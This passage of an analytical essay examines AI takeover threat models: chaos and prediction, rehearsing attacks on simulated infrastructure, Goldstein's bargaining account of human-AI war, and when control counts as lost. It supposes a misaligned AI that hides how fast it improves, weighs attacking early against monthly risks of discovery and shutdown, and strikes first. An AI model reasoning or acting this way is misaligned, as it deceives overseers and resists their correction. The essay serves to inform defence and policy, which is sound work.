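AI Impacts works through a simpler example, an idealised game of pinball. Three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius, stand in a triangle with 5-centimetre gaps between them. The ball moves without friction and rebounds perfectly, and the player tries to keep it bouncing among the disks. AI Impacts then considers two balls travelling side by side towards the same disk, a tiny distance *e* apart.

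1. The disk is curved, so the balls strike it at slightly different angles. If its radius is *R*, the angles differ by at least *e*/*R*.
2. Each ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, which doubles the difference. Their paths now diverge by at least 2*e*/*R*.
3. By the time they have crossed the gap *L* to the next disk, they are at least 2*Le*/*R* apart.

With these measurements 2*L*/*R* is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce and is at least *e* × 5^*N* after *N* bounces. If the error starts at the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, it reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit a disk in the middle while the other missed it.

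| Error at the start | Bounces until the error exceeds a disk's radius |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 4 |
| A thousand times smaller | 8 |
| A million times smaller (about an atom) | 12 |

A thousandfold gain in precision therefore lets the player predict only about four more bounces. The player cannot keep improving, because below the width of an atom, quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more certain.

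AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the idea to people. Single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, and errors in predicting them typically start to grow in less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even a perfect copy would soon stop matching the original. In that case, an AI could not find the ideal words to persuade a guard by trying thousands of sentences on a simulation of him.

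The page also dismisses stories in which a confined AI's remark slightly changes someone's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with machines killing everyone. Some event in the chain would depend on something chaotic.

The pinball result is proven for an ideal table, but the claim about people is much less certain. AI Impacts acknowledges that much human behaviour is predictable and that nobody knows how much chaos in neurons affects what people do. Confidence tricksters can predict people well enough to deceive them without simulating their brains.

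### Planning around what nobody can predict

Professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table rather than try to predict twelve bounces. As AI Impacts describes, they catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers.

People can plan despite chaos, and a capable planner could do the same. It could reject any plan that needs a precise prediction, leave a wide margin for error, or wait for better conditions. In June 1944 the Allied commanders could not have known months ahead what the weather over Normandy would be. They postponed the landings by a day when the forecast was bad and went when it improved.

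A plan with enough margin can succeed despite details that nobody can predict. On 20 July 1944, Stauffenberg brought two explosive charges to Hitler's headquarters but had time to arm only one. Another officer then probably moved his briefcase behind a thick table support, which shielded Hitler from the blast. No planner could have foreseen where the briefcase would end up, but historians generally think both charges together would have killed Hitler wherever it stood.

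A planner can also correct its course as events unfold. People who seed clouds can influence the weather a little, but they have to adjust their actions daily as their prediction errors grow. An attacker doing this has to stay in touch with his forces and know what is happening. Russian commanders north of Kyiv often did not in 2022. Defenders who cannot outthink an AI may therefore still be able to disrupt its attack by cutting its connections.

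The chaos argument explains little of the historical record. Cloud spoiled air strikes over Baghdad in 1991, but the attacks of 1914, 1920, 1941 and 2022 failed mainly because of reinforcements, strikers, reservists and reluctant soldiers. Small, unpredictable influences may have swayed some of those people. But a small influence on one person would not have changed the minds of all twelve million strikers of 1920, and Heninger and Johnson point out that even where single events are chaotic, their statistics are often predictable.

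### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a certain kind of plan fails in 50 of every 100 attempts. The table divides those 50 failures among four causes, with bias and hidden facts counted together as misjudged facts. It also shows what share of the failures from each cause we assume a superhuman planner could prevent. All the figures are invented, because no historian has classified failures in this way.

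| Cause | Failures per 100 attempts | Share removed | Failures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged facts | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| The defender's reaction | 15 | 50% | 7.5 |
| Defection | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Chance | 5 | None | 5 |
| Total | 50 | | 17.5 |

The planner fails in 17.5 per cent of its attempts instead of 50 per cent. If it cannot foresee the defender's reaction at all, it fails in 25 per cent of them.

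Changing the assumed share of failures due to each cause matters more. If chance accounted for 40 per cent of the original failures and misjudged facts for only 10 per cent, the planner would still fail 29.5 per cent of the time. The table also assumes that each failure had only one cause and that removing it would have saved the plan. If Germany had counted the Soviet divisions correctly, the winter might still have defeated it. If one in five of the prevented failures would have happened anyway for another reason, the planner's failure rate would rise from 17.5 to 24 per cent.

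These are failure rates for a given kind of plan. A planner that can wait may reject every plan with a 17.5 per cent chance of failure and look for one with a 2 per cent chance. Whether it can find such a plan depends on how well it can rehearse, who is defending, and how long it can wait.

### Rehearsal in a simulation

An AI could practise parts of a takeover very well. If it had a copy of the software that runs a power grid, it could break into the copy ten thousand times in a night, and each attempt would be much like breaking into the real grid. Israeli pilots prepared in a similar way for their 1967 attack on real airfields, by bombing a mock one.

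A superhuman planner could also simulate how a government would react, but the simulation would be based on what the planner already believed, including any errors. German officers who thought the Soviet Union had 200 divisions would have rehearsed against 200 divisions, however many it really had. If 10,000 simulated attacks succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the planner would know the simulation's success rate to within about half a percentage point, but it still wouldn't know whether the simulation resembled the world.

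The planner has to test its model against real events to find out whether it is accurate. It can do this without risk by studying wars, cyberattacks and panics that others cause. But none of those events includes people who have just discovered that an AI is trying to overthrow them, so the planner won't see how such people behave until its own attempt is under way.

### Defenders who use AI too

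Watts argues that victory in war depends on the difference between the two sides' friction. Similarly, the advantage from planning depends on how much better one side plans than the other. A superhuman planner therefore gains no planning advantage over an equally good one, though it may still have the advantage of surprise.

AI Impacts discusses a more hopeful claim by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence helps most with short-term tasks, where detailed prediction is possible, and less with long-term ones, where everybody relies on rules of thumb. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives.

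The Swedish figures are weak evidence for a claim about superintelligence. Chief executives may need charm as well as intelligence, which would also explain the pattern. AI Impacts doubts the conclusion too, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence still gives some advantage in chaotic systems.

Defenders could instead use AI systems as capable as the attacker. This works only if those systems stay on the defenders' side, and Carlsmith worries that they might join the attack. People would be relying on the defending AI to have different goals from the attacking one, or at least to have more to gain from exposing it than from joining it.

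### Goldstein on misjudged strength

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's bargaining account of war to a conflict between people and AI systems. He gives seven reasons why it would be hard to predict who would win:

- Scores on AI tests do not translate into a chance of victory.
- The two sides might fight over information and control of the internet, in ways that have hardly any precedent.
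- Weapons that kill people, such as germs, may do nothing to a machine, and the reverse.
- No AI has fought a war against humanity before.
- Developers cannot see how an AI will pursue its goals, because training produces its strategies without anyone writing them down.
- AI systems often behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training.
- Machines may make decisions in billionths of a second.

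Several of these problems would also affect the AI. It would have no more experience of such a war than people have, and it could not be sure how its own copies would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

Goldstein thinks the two sides would probably disagree about the odds, whereas if they agreed, they might make a deal even though the outcome was hard to predict. They may analyse the same evidence differently, and either may bluff, since a bluff is more believable when neither side knows the other's real strength. He also expects people to be overconfident, because many assume that an AI can never be more than an obedient tool, and so in effect put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent.

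In one of his examples, war destroys 20 per cent of whatever the two sides are fighting over. People who are certain they will win would then value war at 80 per cent of the original total, while an AI that gives itself an even chance would value it at 40 per cent. Together they want 120 per cent, so no division satisfies both. The AI might then attack knowing that it has only an even chance of winning, because the people see no reason to offer it anything.

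Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power, excluding much stronger ones because they would have as little reason to bargain with humans as humans have to bargain with ants. A superhuman planner could still fall within those limits, because planning ability is not the same as power. A brilliant strategist confined to a few data centres may have worse odds than a mediocre one with an army. If an AI did become overwhelmingly strong, its errors would matter less, because humans would very probably lose even if it mistook a 99 per cent chance of success for certainty.

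### Pressure to act early

An AI that can wait indefinitely is best placed to avoid repeating past failures, because it never has to attack at poor odds. But an AI may not be able to wait, because developers replace old models with new ones whose goals may differ, engineers improve their monitoring, and another AI may try to seize power first.

Suppose a planner has a 60 per cent chance of success today and expects a 90 per cent chance in a year. The table shows its overall chance of success if it waits a year, for different monthly risks that people discover its intentions and shut it down.

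| Monthly risk of discovery | Chance of surviving the year and then succeeding |
|---|---|
| 1% | 80% |
| 3% | 62% |
| 5% | 49% |

With these figures, the planner should attack now if the monthly risk is above about 3.3 per cent. It would fail four times in ten despite being well calibrated. The Turkish officers of 2016 faced a similar choice.

People may feel pressure to act early too. Goldstein describes a *power shift*, in which one side expects the other to become much stronger and so cannot trust it to keep a bargain. Suppose humans and an AI divide a resource this year and again next year. A war would destroy 20 per cent of the resource in each year it affected, and the winner would keep the rest. Humans have a 90 per cent chance of winning now but would have only a 20 per cent chance next year. If they attack now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.44 years' worth of the resource.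 If they wait, the AI can demand at least 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, next year, because it could expect that much from a war. That leaves humans with at most 36 per cent. Even if the AI gave them everything this year, they would get only 1.36 years' worth in total, so they do better to attack now.

An AI that expects people to attack before it becomes too powerful has a reason to strike first. It also has a reason to hide how fast it is improving, since people who do not notice the shift in power will not start a war to prevent it. If the deception worked, the AI could wait. Good measurement of AI systems helps people act in time, but it also makes this deception harder, which may push the AI to gamble on an early attack.

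### A date or a range

Even with excellent modelling, an AI has only some probability of success. The claim that human control ends when an AI *could* succeed therefore fits a range of dates, unless someone specifies how high that probability has to be.

How much this matters depends on how fast the chance rises. If it went from 10 to 90 per cent in two months, "the spring of 2031" would be precise enough for almost any purpose, but if the same rise took ten years, two careful people could disagree about the date by most of a decade. Goldstein gives reasons to expect sudden jumps, including abilities that appear abruptly as models grow and AI systems that improve their successors. We cannot learn from the history of coups and invasions how fast the chance will rise, because that depends on how quickly AI progresses.

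An AI's chance of success can also fall, because it depends on what the AI can reach as well as on how clever it is. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the access and permissions its task requires, and preparing emergency plans that people can carry out quickly. If such measures cut an AI's chance of success from 60 to 30 per cent, anyone who had defined loss of control as a 50 per cent chance would have to say that people had regained control. That cannot happen after a true point of no return. Where that point lies depends on what people are still able and willing to do.

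### After a failed attempt

A failed takeover attempt would show the danger to people who had not believed in it. It might fit what Stix and colleagues call *bounded* loss of control, which causes great damage but which people can contain, perhaps with great sacrifice. They contrast it with *strict* loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The optimist has some historical support. The raid on Pearl Harbor united Americans within a day. After Turkey's failed coup of 2016, Erdoğan's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, and he gained greater powers. In Little's model of coups, surviving an attempt can make a regime harder to overthrow.

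The coup against Gorbachev failed, but he never recovered his authority. Power passed to Yeltsin and the leaders of the other republics, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of December. Defeating an attempt to seize power does not return power to those who held it before if someone else is in a position to take it.

For AI, that someone could be another developer's system. In Kokotajlo's example of the confined AI, people could oppose the rival systems only with another misaligned AI. Shutting down the first attacker would not help much, because engineers would also have to find all its copies, including any on computers they did not know about. They would also have reason to suspect every system trained the same way.

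Repeated attempts could eventually defeat even a good defence. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success and people learn nothing from the failures, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 67 per cent. If people respond well enough to halve the next attempt's chance after every failure, the overall chance is 34 per cent. Attackers may learn too, since a later AI could read about its predecessors' mistakes.

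A war that nobody won quickly might also be hard to stop. Goldstein argues that people limit their wars with the help of conventions both sides recognise, such as not crossing a coastline or not bombing cities. An AI may have no cities or coastline of its own, so it is less clear what limits the two sides would agree on.

### Whether control has gone

The claim that people lose control once an AI could succeed in an attack does not require success to be certain. A hostage whose captor has a pistol that misfires one time in five is still not in control, because his safety depends on the captor's intentions. Carlsmith argues that people's safety likewise depends on an AI's intentions once it has a decisive advantage. The AI can also choose when to attack, and people cannot force it to attack while its odds are bad.

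The objector can answer that a one in five chance of failure gives people something to bargain with. If a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one 0, and its present situation 0.85, it should not attack with an 80 per cent chance of success. People can discourage it further by improving their defences or its situation, and as long as that works, they still influence what happens. This argument depends on the AI being fairly content with less than everything. If its present situation were worth only 0.1, a 20 per cent chance of success would be enough to tempt it.

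The objector is right that a forecast that an AI could take over cannot by itself show that control ended on a particular day, because the forecast gives a probability, which may be too high and which people may be able to reduce. But the hostage comparison fits when that probability is near the top of the range. People who face an AI that would have an 80 per cent chance of taking over if it tried have already lost most of their control, even if it never tries.

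Anyone who has to decide when to act should therefore use a low threshold. If a government would not accept a 10 per cent chance that an AI could overthrow it, it should treat control as lost for its purposes when its estimate reaches 10 per cent, or somewhat earlier, since the estimate may be too low. The past failures of confident planners do not justify waiting until the estimate reaches 90 per cent.
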